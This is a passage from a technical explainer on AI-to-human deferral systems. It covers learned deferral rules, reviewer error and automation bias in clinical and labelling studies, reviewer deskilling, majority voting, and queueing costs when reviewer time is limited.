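On simulated data with 1,000 training cases, where the best achievable error was 7.5 percent, the exact method reached 11.2 percent, the new loss 17.8 percent and the best earlier method 21.4 percent. Differences were much smaller on tasks with real human answers. These are the accuracies of the whole team:

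| Task | Confidence threshold | Comparative rule | New loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting reoffending | 67.8% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| Everyday objects, small images | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| Hate speech | 92.6% | 92.1% | 92.4% |
| Distorted images, level 80 | 91.0% | 90.8% | 91.2% |
| Distorted images, level 95 | 87.5% | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Distorted images, level 110 | 80.9% | 79.2% | 80.2% |
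| Distorted images, level 125 | 75.6% | 74.3% | 75.5% |
| Collapsed lung on X-ray | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| Airspace opacity on X-ray | 89.9% | 90.5% | 91.3% |

The plain threshold outperformed the comparative rule on six of the nine tasks and the new loss on five. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the comparative rule first because they say it often outperforms the threshold, but these results don't support that claim. The most likely explanation is that the estimates of human error were noisy. The distorted-image tasks had only about 1,200 images, and the threshold had its largest advantage on one of them. It's also possible that human error on these tasks rises with the model's uncertainty, so the comparative rule could improve little on the threshold.

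The choice of cases affects fairness as well as accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral to a simulated reviewer on tweets and measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The difference was 22.6 percentage points for the model alone and 3 for the reviewer alone, but 44.9 for the team under the comparative rule.

### Few labels, changing reviewers and unpredictable errors

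All of these methods need cases with known right answers. They differ in how many of those cases a human must also have answered:

| Method | Human answers needed |
| --- | --- |
| Confidence threshold | None to rank the cases, some to choose the cutoff |
| Comparative rule, trained in stages | A sample of the cases |
| Joint training with a surrogate loss | Every training case |
| Exact linear method | Every training case, though the set can be small |

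Human answers are expensive, so joint training can often use only a small part of the data. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) analyses when joint training is still worthwhile. Let $v$ and $w$ be the VC dimensions of the model and the deferral rule. VC dimension measures flexibility as the size of the largest set of cases that can be labelled in every possible way. In the worst case, the extra error from training in stages rather than jointly is at least $1/(v+1)$, and with well-chosen models it is at most $w/v$. The lower bound is 10 percentage points for a very simple model with $v = 9$, but only 0.1 points for one with $v = 999$. A flexible model has less need to specialise because it can fit both the human's cases and its own.

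Training in stages also helps when human answers are scarce, because the model can learn from every case with a known answer and only the deferral rule needs the human ones. Under either approach, though, the number of human answers needed grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable margin of error, so halving the margin takes about four times as many answers.

Developers can extend a small set of human answers by predicting the missing ones. Mozannar and Sontag trained a predictor of human error on 5,000 images with human labels, then applied it to 50,000 images without any. Joint training on the combined set gave a team accuracy of 96.3 percent. The comparative rule reached 95.1 percent, no better than the average human annotator alone (95.2 percent). *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) instead limits how many human answers the training procedure may request.

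In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) try to predict a reviewer's errors from as few as 20 answers. Their network learns from many reviewers how a few past answers relate to later mistakes, so it can estimate the accuracy of someone who was not in the training data. They report that its results quickly approach those of a system trained on every reviewer's full set of answers.

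The reviewers were artificial, however, and their errors were unusually easy to learn. The task had ten classes, and each reviewer was always right on eight of them and always wrong on the other two. Twenty labels gave two examples per class, and one was enough to tell whether the reviewer got that class right. Two examples would not be enough to distinguish a radiologist who misses 10 percent of one kind of tumour from one who misses 20 percent.

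Adding reviewers can weaken the model's training on its own task. If every reviewer who is right adds a term to the 2020 loss, the best shares become $q_y/(1 + a_1 + \dots + a_J)$ for $J$ reviewers. With ten reviewers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the possible answers together get only 10 percent of the total share, so training does little to teach the model its own task. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) finds that systems with several reviewers are more prone to this than systems with one, and credits only one correct reviewer per case. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) keeps reviewers from taking share away from the answers by estimating the model's and the reviewers' chances of being right separately.

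Reviewers' accuracy also changes over time, so a deferral rule trained on their answers from last year, or even from earlier the same day, may be out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. If a model wrongly flags 22 percent of a set of healthy scans, deferring them to these radiologists would remove about 5 errors per 100 scans in the early morning but add about 6 in the late morning.

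Mou and colleagues let the human's estimated accuracy vary over time. Their network takes in each new case and whether the reviewer's last checked answer was right, and it keeps a running memory of earlier inputs. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer on images, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were simulated, though on the image task their accuracy followed the changes in real annotators' accuracy. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers a related situation, where the available reviewers change while the system is still learning.

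A rule like this can estimate the reviewer's accuracy only from deferred cases that someone later checks. If it stops deferring because the reviewer seems tired, it also stops collecting evidence of whether the reviewer has recovered. It can then predict recovery only from patterns in past days' data, such as people improving after lunch.

Finally, human error may not be predictable from the input. If nothing in the input indicates when the reviewer will be wrong, the best estimate of $h(x)$ is the same for every case. Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer is equivalent to the reject option in this situation, so the human data help only to set the cutoff. More training can't improve on that. The system needs different inputs, such as whether the reviewer will have the patient's earlier scans.

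*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both who answers a case and what extra material that person receives, with a penalty for each. Suppose reviewer A errs on 30 percent of some cases without the patient's file and on 10 percent with it, while reviewer B errs on 20 percent either way. If the penalty for fetching the file is equivalent to 0.05 errors per case, A with the file totals 0.15, against 0.20 for B, so A is the better choice. A rule that considered only accuracy without the file would choose B.

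### Why a fixed formula can do worse than either party

It is tempting to skip the training and simply follow whichever party is more confident. This might seem safe if both are well calibrated, so that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. It can still do worse than both parties, as in these invented cases:

| Cases | Human's confidence | Model's confidence | Human wrong | Model wrong | More confident party wrong |
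| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 80% | 90% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 300 | | | 50 | 50 | 60 |

In the third group, both parties always give the same answer. Each party is perfectly calibrated. For example, the human is wrong on 40 of the 200 cases answered with 80 percent confidence. But whenever the two disagree, the more confident one is wrong, so the combination makes 60 errors, while either party alone would make 50.

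Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study fixed rules that turn the parties' calibrated probabilities into an answer to a yes-or-no question. They prove that if a rule is never less accurate than the worst party on any task, it must essentially always follow the same party. Averaging the probabilities and deferring every case below a fixed level of model confidence both work on some tasks, but on others they are less accurate than every party involved.

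The one exception is that a rule may safely switch to another party that is completely certain, because a calibrated party that reports 100 percent confidence is never wrong. Peng and colleagues give the example of sports officials who leave clear-cut line calls to a machine. A confidence of 95 percent isn't enough, because it is an average over many cases and may be far too high in exactly those where the two parties disagree.

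The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that learns from cases both the human and the model have answered, because those data show which of them tends to be right when they disagree. It also doesn't apply if their errors are known to be independent, but that is a poor assumption because cases that are hard for one are often hard for the other. An operator therefore can't know that a threshold lowers team risk without human answers to at least some of the cases it would defer.

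### When neither party is good enough

A comparative rule chooses the better of the model and the reviewers, even when both are often wrong. In the 1,000-case example, the model gets 40 percent of the hard group wrong. Deferring those cases is the better choice, but the reviewers will still get 30 percent of them wrong.

Many systems have a third option, which is to give no answer or fall back on a safe default. A moderation system can hold a comment back, and a clinic can order another test. If an error costs $C$, a review costs $k$ and withholding costs $w$, the expected costs are:

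- $C\,m(x)$ if the model answers
- $C\,h(x) + k$ if a human answers
- $w$ if nobody does

The system should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. With $C = 10$, $w = 2$ and no loss from reviews, the three options have expected losses of 4, 3 and 2 on each hard case, so the system should withhold an answer. With these values, an answer is worth giving only if the more accurate of the system and the human errs less than 20 percent of the time.

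Withholding is simple, in principle, to add to a learned rule. Mozannar and Sontag's proof also covers a general version of their loss in which every action has its own penalty, and minimizing that loss selects the action with the lowest expected penalty. Withholding can be one more action. The fixed penalty of the old reject option suits it well because nobody answers afterwards, so there is no second error rate to estimate.

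In the 1,000-case example, the best policy that withholds no cases defers the medium and hard groups, resulting in 53 errors and a loss of 530. Withholding the hard group instead adds a loss of 200 but avoids 30 errors, bringing the total to 430. An operator who used the reviewers' 6 percent average would estimate the loss from reviewing a hard case at 0.6 instead of 3, and so would never withhold a case.

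An evaluation of the system has to count the cases it withholds as well as those it answers. After the change, the system makes 23 errors on 900 answered cases, or 2.6 percent, compared with 5.3 percent before. That error rate would be the same even if each withheld case carried a loss of 20 and the policy made overall results much worse.

The harm from withholding depends on the situation. Delaying a comment usually does little harm, but leaving a scan without a result may delay a cancer diagnosis. In the Austin incident, the car had already stopped for the school bus, and the safe default was to stay there until the children had boarded. If wrongly passing the bus is 1,000 times as harmful as that wait, asking the agent is worthwhile only if the agent's chance of error on such a question is below 1 in 1,000.

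## How the handover changes the reviewer's accuracy

A deferral rule needs an estimate of the reviewers' error rate, which operators usually take from answers people gave without AI in their workflow. That estimate can be wrong even for identical cases, because the handover changes how reviewers work. They may know that the model deferred the case, they see a different mix of cases, and over the months they lose practice on the cases the model handles.

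### Telling reviewers that the model deferred

Motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti take far more photographs than scientists can look through, and about seven in ten show no animal. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) built a system that filters out the empty photographs and defers about 1 percent of the total to people. They then showed 198 people recruited on Prolific 80 deferred photographs each, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half, and varied the message that came with each photograph.

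| What participants saw | Right on the deferred photographs | Errors removed per 100 deferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% | 8.4 |
| That the model had deferred | 61.9% | 11.9 |
| The model's prediction | about 56% | about 6 |
| Both | about 59% | about 9 |

(The figures in the last two rows are calculated from the paper's averages for pairs of conditions.) Telling people only that the model had deferred increased the gain from deferral by about 40 percent. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the message to mean that the photograph was difficult, and so concentrated harder, but they didn't measure how long anyone looked.

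Showing the prediction did harm because wrong predictions changed people's answers more than right ones did. When participants saw only the prediction, their accuracy fell by 8.7 points, to 41.9 percent, on photographs the model got wrong and rose by 5.1 points on those it got right. Without any message, people already agreed with the model on 70 percent of the photographs it got right and 45 percent of those it got wrong, so a larger share of answers could change when the model was wrong.

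The table probably overstates the benefit of deferral. The model was right on 57.7 percent of all the photographs this system would defer, not 50 percent. People who hadn't seen its prediction were right on 66.3 percent of the photographs it got right and 50.5 percent of those it got wrong. Across all the deferred photographs, they would therefore be right on about 60 percent, only 2 points better than the model. With a margin that small, whether deferral helps could depend on the message. It's also unclear how long the benefit would last in a real queue, where every case carries the same message.

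A medical experiment found that a deferral message can also do harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 US clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure in an online survey based on 45 real cases. These patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition has its own treatment. Each clinician handled three cases alone, then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition.

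About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw every score. For the others, the system withheld all the wrong scores and a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so they were testing how people react to a deferral, not how well a rule chooses one. These are the results for the conditions on which the system would withhold its score:

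| | Treatment decisions right | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's score shown, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong scores. They missed 42 percent under deferral, a statistically significant increase from 31 percent without AI. Their accuracy fell from 62 to 55 percent, but this change was not statistically significant. An operator who had tested these clinicians without AI would have estimated $h_D$ at 38 percent, but the estimate under deferral was 45 percent. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one. If so, comparing error rates understates the harm.

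The clinicians had to confirm that a deferral was not evidence for or against the condition, but some may have read it as a "no" anyway. Another explanation is that the model deferred on only some conditions, so a clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and a deferral on heart failure may settle for pneumonia. This can't happen with the wildlife photographs, because the model has only one answer to show or withhold, and that difference may explain why the message helped with the photographs. The unaided cases also always came first, so tiredness may account for part of the difference in accuracy.

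Familiarity with decision support tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used one in their practice, but by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians.

### A queue with more positive cases

Deferral changes how often each answer is correct among the cases the reviewer sees. Suppose fewer than 1 in 100 scans in a screening programme show cancer, and the model defers scans when it puts the probability of cancer between 30 and 70 percent. If its probabilities are calibrated, between 30 and 70 percent of the deferred scans will show cancer.

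Less drastic rules have the same effect. According to *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, radiologists could skip the 47 percent of exams with the lowest AI scores, but would miss 7 percent of the cancers. Cancer would then be about 1.75 times as common in the exams they still read (0.93/0.53). The study estimates their accuracy on those exams by "assuming invariance of reader behavior", but psychologists have good evidence that behaviour does change.

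When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on tasks such as baggage screening and reading medical images. With rare targets, people wanted far more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80 in their criterion), but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from everything else, did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger criterion shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

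Deferral usually reverses this effect. If it makes positive cases more common, reviewers should miss fewer of them and raise more false alarms. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) report high rates of both errors among students who looked for cancerous white blood cells. When 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1 percent of them. When 90 percent did, they mistook more than half of the healthy cells for cancerous ones.

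Radiologists show the same pattern. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, they read old screening exams again in a set with many more cancers than usual. The original readings caught a markedly smaller share of the cancers than the new ones but cleared more of the healthy women.

The effect on $h_D$ depends on whether reviewers adjust to the new mix. A reviewer's sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average positive and the average negative case, in units of the noise in the reviewer's impression. In the standard model, if $d'$ is 2, 10 percent of cases are positive and the reviewer uses the criterion that gives the fewest errors, the reviewer misses 54 percent of the positives, raises false alarms on 1.8 percent of the negatives and errs on 7 percent of all cases.

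If half the cases in the deferred queue are positive, the same criterion gives an error rate of 28 percent. The best criterion for the new queue gives 16 percent. An operator who knows the reviewer's old rates of misses and false alarms could therefore overestimate $h_D$, while one who uses the 7 percent average would underestimate it badly. (The example assumes that deferred cases are as easy to tell apart as the rest. They usually aren't, so real error rates would be higher.)

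To adjust to a new mix of cases, people need some way to find out that it has changed. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies that gave feedback after every case. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin lesions, volunteers who got no feedback didn't become stricter when targets were rare, and a criterion learned with feedback carried over into the next block of images. A reviewer who moves from an ordinary queue to a deferred one, and never learns how the cases turned out, may therefore stay too strict. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, rarer targets led to more misses but no fewer false alarms, so the effect isn't always a simple change of criterion.

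Operators can use feedback to move the criterion deliberately. Epping and colleagues tried this with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete to label medical images. Users received feedback on a third of the images. The rest needed labels, and 20 percent of those showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of feedback images that showed cancerous cells from 20 to 50 percent, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

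A deferred queue also lacks easy cases, which reviewers can use to practise and quickly confirm that they are right. None of these experiments removed easy cases while keeping the share of positives fixed, so they don't show how much the lack of easy cases affects accuracy.

### Losing practice over months and years

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that checks its work with both an automated checker and trained people. As the checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organisation spends less on practice and training. The people are then less able to take over when the checker fails.

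In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation with a very good checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, and one with a weaker checker catches 86.8 percent. When the checkers fail, the first catches only 21.5 percent and the second 75.0 percent. After ten periods of retraining, the difference is about 6 points. These percentages depend on parameters that Gan and Gan chose, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large the effect is in any real workplace.

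Two studies offer limited evidence that people lose skill when they practise less. In an observational study of colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4 percent afterwards. This relative fall of about a fifth could partly reflect changes in effort or in the mix of patients. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted skill at a manual landing approach better than total experience did.

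Deferral differs slightly from this model because reviewers keep practising on the cases they receive. They lose practice on the cases the AI system keeps, which matters if the system breaks down or the operator lowers coverage. Retraining may come too late if it starts only then. Gan and Gan calculate that if skill falls by 10 percent per period and new training takes four periods to work, people need to start with about 1.37 times the required skill ($1/0.9^3$).

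Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who supervise AI agents stop doing the work themselves, lose the skill to judge it and begin to approve whatever looks fluent. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and contains no new measurements. Much of it concerns people who approve an agent's proposals, so it applies less to reviewers who decide cases from scratch, though those reviewers can lose practice too.

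They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise. Their remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and planted errors to test whether a supervisor is still paying attention.

Giving reviewers unaided practice may add very few errors to a deferral system's total. In the 1,000-case example, the model errs on 1 percent of easy cases and the reviewers on 2 percent. Sending the reviewers 50 easy cases for practice would add half an error on average, plus the cost of the reviews. Total errors would still fall if the practice lowered the reviewers' error rate on the 100 hard cases by more than half a percentage point.

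### Does a stronger AI stop people from correcting it?

Campagner and colleagues examined seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three of the studies, the final decisions were more accurate than both the doctors' first answers and the AI. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate than the doctors with its help. It was also better than the unaided doctors in those four studies, so the paper proposes a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness or ability to correct it. Their counts allow a more direct check:

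| Study | AI's lead over unaided doctors | Doctors kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Doctors adopted the AI's right answer when they were wrong | Final decisions beat both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 11 points | 86% | 41% | No |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 10 points | 85% | 37% | No |
| Knee MRI | 4 points | 91% | 16% | No |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 3 points | 85% | 34% | No |
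| Spinal X-rays | −1 point | 90% | 81% | Yes |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | −3 points | 78% | 34% | Yes |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | −4 points | 64% | 77% | Yes |

Doctors kept their right answers at least 85 percent of the time in all four studies with a stronger AI, so the counts don't show erosion. They gave up right answers most often in the study where the AI was weakest relative to them. The bigger problem in the four failures was that doctors kept their wrong answers. In the ECG study, they kept their answer over the AI's 173 times and were right in only 71 of those cases.

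This is partly arithmetic, because when an AI is more accurate than the doctors, it is right in most disagreements, so overruling it will more often be a mistake even if the doctors' habits stay the same. The studies also covered different tasks and used different AIs, some of them simulated, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a stronger AI.

These doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them from the influence that Bondi and colleagues observed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee agents also form their own judgment first. A system that actually defers a case can go further and never show the reviewer the model's answer.

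### Adding reviewers

If one reviewer isn't accurate enough, an operator might ask three and take the majority answer. Suppose each reviewer errs with probability $e$ on every case, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if at least two of them are, which has a probability of

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

If three reviewers each have an error rate of 30 percent and err independently, their majority vote is wrong 21.6 percent of the time. On the 100 hard cases of the running example, the two extra reviewers would remove an average of 8.4 errors with 200 more reviews, or about 24 reviews per error removed.

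Even this modest gain requires that the cases be equally difficult. These invented groups all have an average error rate of 30 percent, and the reviewers' errors are independent within each case:

| Chance that a reviewer errs | One reviewer | Majority of three | Very large panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% on every case | 30% | 21.6% | 0% |
| 10% on half the cases, 50% on the others | 30% | 26.4% | 25% |
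| 5% on two-thirds of the cases, 80% on the others | 30% | 30.3% | 33.3% |
| 0% on 70% of the cases, 100% on the others | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, some feature misleads everyone on the same 30 cases in 100, so adding reviewers doesn't improve accuracy. In the row above it, a majority does slightly worse than one person because most people get the difficult cases wrong and outvote the few who don't. The same thing happened to the students in Epping and colleagues' study when cancerous cells were rare and individuals missed more than half of them. Larger groups missed even more. In most other conditions, larger groups did better, so a shared bias doesn't always cancel the benefit of adding reviewers.

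Agreement between reviewers can also come from what the system shows them. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked AI-generated advertisements in which AI judges had flagged possible faults. The reviewers accepted 75 percent of the flags about how a product looked, although only 46 percent of such flags were right when checked against labels people had made without seeing the flags. The flags also made the reviewers more alike. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when the flags were hidden, but about as many as the others when they were visible. An operator who measured quality by agreement would have counted this as an improvement.

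Epping and colleagues found a way to correct some shared biases. When the feedback images had the lower share of cancerous cells, a panel of nine DiagnosUs users who answered yes or no missed 28 percent of the cancerous cells. Other users gave probabilities, which the researchers adjusted using images with known answers, first for each person and then for the average of nine people. After these adjustments, the panels missed around 9 percent of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on only about 3 percent of healthy ones. The method works when people rank the cases well but all set their criterion too high, and it can't help when they see no difference between a cancerous cell and a healthy one.

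Extra readings can still be worthwhile in practice. In the breast screening study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, additional readings prompted by an AI found more cancers but increased the workload by 6 percent and the number of women called back by 11.3 percent. Additional AI reviewers may bring less variety than additional people. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature journals. The AI reviewers' points overlapped with each other, while humans raised most of the points that no other reviewer did.

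### Time, specialists and new information

Shared difficulty falls only if reviewers become more accurate on the cases that are also hard for the model. More time helps when reviewers got those cases wrong through haste, but not when the screenshot they are judging is blurred. It may not correct a badly set criterion either. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the prevalence effect between tasks with and without time limits, though they cite an experiment in which forcing people to wait before answering weakened the effect.

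Specialists help with cases that are hard because they require rare knowledge, especially knowledge the model hasn't learned. But they are still subject to many of the same biases as less specialized reviewers. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far rare targets shifted their criterion. In the respiratory failure experiment, deferral raised the rate of missed treatments by 11 points among physicians and by 10 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have less training.

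The most direct way to reduce shared difficulty is to give the reviewer new information, as when a clinician examines the patient as well as the scan. Gan and Gan use the standard result that the squares of $d'$ add up when sources of evidence are independent. Suppose half the deferred cases are positive and a reviewer has a $d'$ of 1, and so an error rate of 31 percent. A further, independent test with a $d'$ of 1.5 would be wrong 23 percent of the time alone. Together, the reviewer and the test have a $d'$ of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 1.8$ and an error rate of 18 percent. Adding a colleague who looks at the same scan and picks up exactly the same evidence would leave the error rate at 31 percent.

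## When reviewers' time is limited

Second opinions, longer reviews and extra tests take reviewers' time, which is fixed for most operators. Reviewer capacity is the number of cases reviewers can handle in a given time at a given level of accuracy. If an operator defers more cases than that, cases wait, reviewers make more mistakes, or both, but the model's own curve stays the same.

### Spending a fixed budget

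Suppose reviewers can look at only a share $b$ of all cases, and every review takes equally long. The best rule is then the comparative rule, which defers the cases with the largest $m(x) - h(x)$ and leaves out any where the difference is negative. If a rule deferred one case and kept another with a larger difference, swapping them would remove more errors with the same number of reviews.

Reviews usually differ in length, so the real budget is in minutes. If case $x$ takes $t(x)$ minutes and an error costs $C$, the operator should rank cases by the expected saving per minute,

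$$\frac{C\,[m(x) - h(x)]}{t(x)}$$

and work down the list until the time runs out. (Reviewers can't do half a case, so the last choice or two may be slightly off.) The saving per minute at the point where the list stops is roughly what one more minute of review would be worth. If that is more than a minute of a reviewer's pay, the operator should hire.

The ranking can put the hardest cases second. Here is the 1,000-case example with invented review times:

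| Group | Cases | Minutes per review | Errors removed per 100 reviews | Errors removed per 100 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 700 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Medium | 200 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hard | 100 | 12 | 10 | 0.83 |

With 400 minutes, reviewers can check all the medium cases and remove 4 errors, or check 33 hard cases and remove 3.3. Starting with the hard cases removes more errors only if each one takes less than five times as long as a medium case.

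Hard cases plausibly take longer to review, because whatever makes the model unsure, such as a faint lesion or two records that disagree, often gives a person more to check too. In the example, the medium and hard groups make up 30 percent of the cases but would take 70 percent of the time needed to review everything. A model that decides the other 70 percent of cases alone would therefore save only 30 percent of the reviewers' time. An operator who planned with the average review time over all cases, 2.3 minutes, would set aside 690 minutes for the 300 deferred cases, which need 1,600.

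### Waiting for a reviewer

A ranked list works if the operator can collect a day's cases before choosing. When cases arrive one at a time and need an answer soon, some will have to wait even if reviewers have enough time in total.

In the simplest queue, cases arrive independently at an average rate $\lambda$, and one reviewer handles them in order at an average rate $\mu$, with review times that vary randomly (following an exponential distribution). The mean time from arrival to answer is

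$$\frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

Suppose the reviewer can handle 60 cases an hour. If 48 arrive each hour, the reviewer is busy 80 percent of the time and cases take an average of 5 minutes, including the wait and the review. If 57 arrive, the average rises to 20 minutes. At 60 or more, the queue keeps growing. If the system receives 480 cases an hour, lowering coverage, the share of cases it decides itself, from 90 to about 88 percent would raise the average from 5 to 20 minutes.

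One more deferral adds more delay than these averages suggest, because it also holds up the cases behind it. The average number of cases in the system is $\lambda/(\mu-\lambda)$, so each extra arrival adds a total of $\mu/(\mu-\lambda)^2$ hours of waiting and review. That is 25 minutes at 48 arrivals an hour and 400 minutes at 57. A rule that counts only the reviewer's one minute of work will defer far too much when the reviewer is busy.

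### A threshold that moves with the backlog

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) include the costs of review and waiting in the deferral rule. Questions arrive one at a time, and a language model answers each with a confidence level based on how often its repeated answers agree. The system either returns the answer or queues the question for experts. A wrong answer costs $c_e$, each review has a fixed cost, and each waiting question adds a small cost every round.

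Let $M(n)$ be the marginal cost of deferral when $n$ questions are already waiting. It consists of the cost of the review plus the expected rise in all future costs from making the queue longer. The best policy defers when

$$c_e\,m(x) > M(n)$$

Because $M(n)$ rises with the backlog, the policy might send a question to an expert when the queue is empty but return the model's answer to the same question when five other questions are waiting.

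In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and the experts finish a waiting question in 35 percent of rounds. A question that joins an empty queue waits about 1.9 rounds on average, so the total penalty for deferring it is at least 0.31. So even when the experts are idle, the best policy never defers a question the model has less than a 31 percent chance of getting wrong.

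The experts in this model always give the right answer. For reviewers who make mistakes, the rule becomes

$$c_e\,[m(x) - h(x)] > M(n)$$

Accounting for reviewers' errors can reverse the decision to defer. In the 1,000-case example, the model errs on 40 percent of the hard group, so with a deferral cost of 0.31, the original rule would defer those cases. But the reviewers err on 30 percent of them, so each deferral would reduce expected errors by only 0.10, which is less than the deferral cost.

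Reviewers' mistakes would also distort what the system learns. Saketos and colleagues assume that the operator doesn't know in advance how accurate the model is at each confidence level, and estimates it from the experts' answers. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and errors are independent, at the medium group's rates of 10 percent for the model and 8 percent for the reviewer. The model and the reviewer will then disagree on 16.4 percent of questions. A system that treats the reviewer's answers as correct will count every disagreement as a model error and defer more than it should.

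Learning when to defer is difficult even with perfect experts, because nobody checks the answers the system keeps. If the model gets the first few questions at some confidence level right by chance, the system may stop deferring those questions and so never collect the checked answers that would show the model is weak on them. The proposed method therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough checked answers are available. Over 100,000 medical exam questions, its total loss was about 100 units higher than the best possible policy's, compared with about 2,240 units higher for a version that used plain averages.

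The speed of the experts made a large difference to accuracy in a simulated task where the model alone was right 67.8 percent of the time:

| Chance that the experts finish a waiting question in a round | Average threshold (defer if the model's accuracy is lower) | System accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 27% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 51% | 84.5% |
| 60% | 66% | 90.7% |
| 80% | 76% | 96.0% |
| 100% | 88% | 99.4% |

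The model and its confidence levels are the same in every row. When experts are slow, the operator can defer only the questions on which the model does worst.

These figures count every deferred question as correct. In another run, where the experts finished a question in half of the rounds and the penalty for waiting was very small, the system deferred 49.6 percent of questions and reached 91.3 percent accuracy. If the experts had erred on a fifth of the deferred questions, accuracy would have been 81.3 percent. That is still well above the model's accuracy, but the improvement would have been only 58 percent as large.

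Ignoring the queue worked badly when the experts were slow. On the medical questions, when the experts had a 20 percent chance of finishing a question each round, two rules that ignored the backlog kept the queue full in 41 to 56 percent of rounds. Their excess cost was more than 200 times that of the best queue-aware rule. The difference disappeared when the experts answered immediately. It was small on school maths problems because the model got 95 percent of them right, so the system rarely needed the experts.

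### Reviewers who make more mistakes under load

The queue models assume that a busy reviewer is as accurate as a rested one. If that's wrong, deferral can raise team risk. In the 1,000-case example, deferring the 300 medium and hard cases leaves 7 model errors and 46 human errors. If the workload raises the reviewers' errors by half, to 69, the team makes 76 errors and team risk is 7.6 percent, higher than the 6.7 percent without deferral. The model's selective risk is 1.0 percent whether the reviewers make 46 errors or 69.

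The gain over the model alone disappears once reviewers make about 30 percent more errors (60 instead of 46), but a smaller rise would be enough to change the best policy. Deferring only the hard group gives 57 errors in total, so if adding the medium group raises the reviewers' errors by more than 9 percent, leaving the medium cases with the model produces fewer errors.

This changes the stopping point from the earlier sections, where team risk was lowest at $m = h$. Suppose reviewers already have $n$ cases, and one more raises their chance of error on each of those by $\epsilon$. Deferring it reduces errors only if

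$$m - h > n\,\epsilon$$

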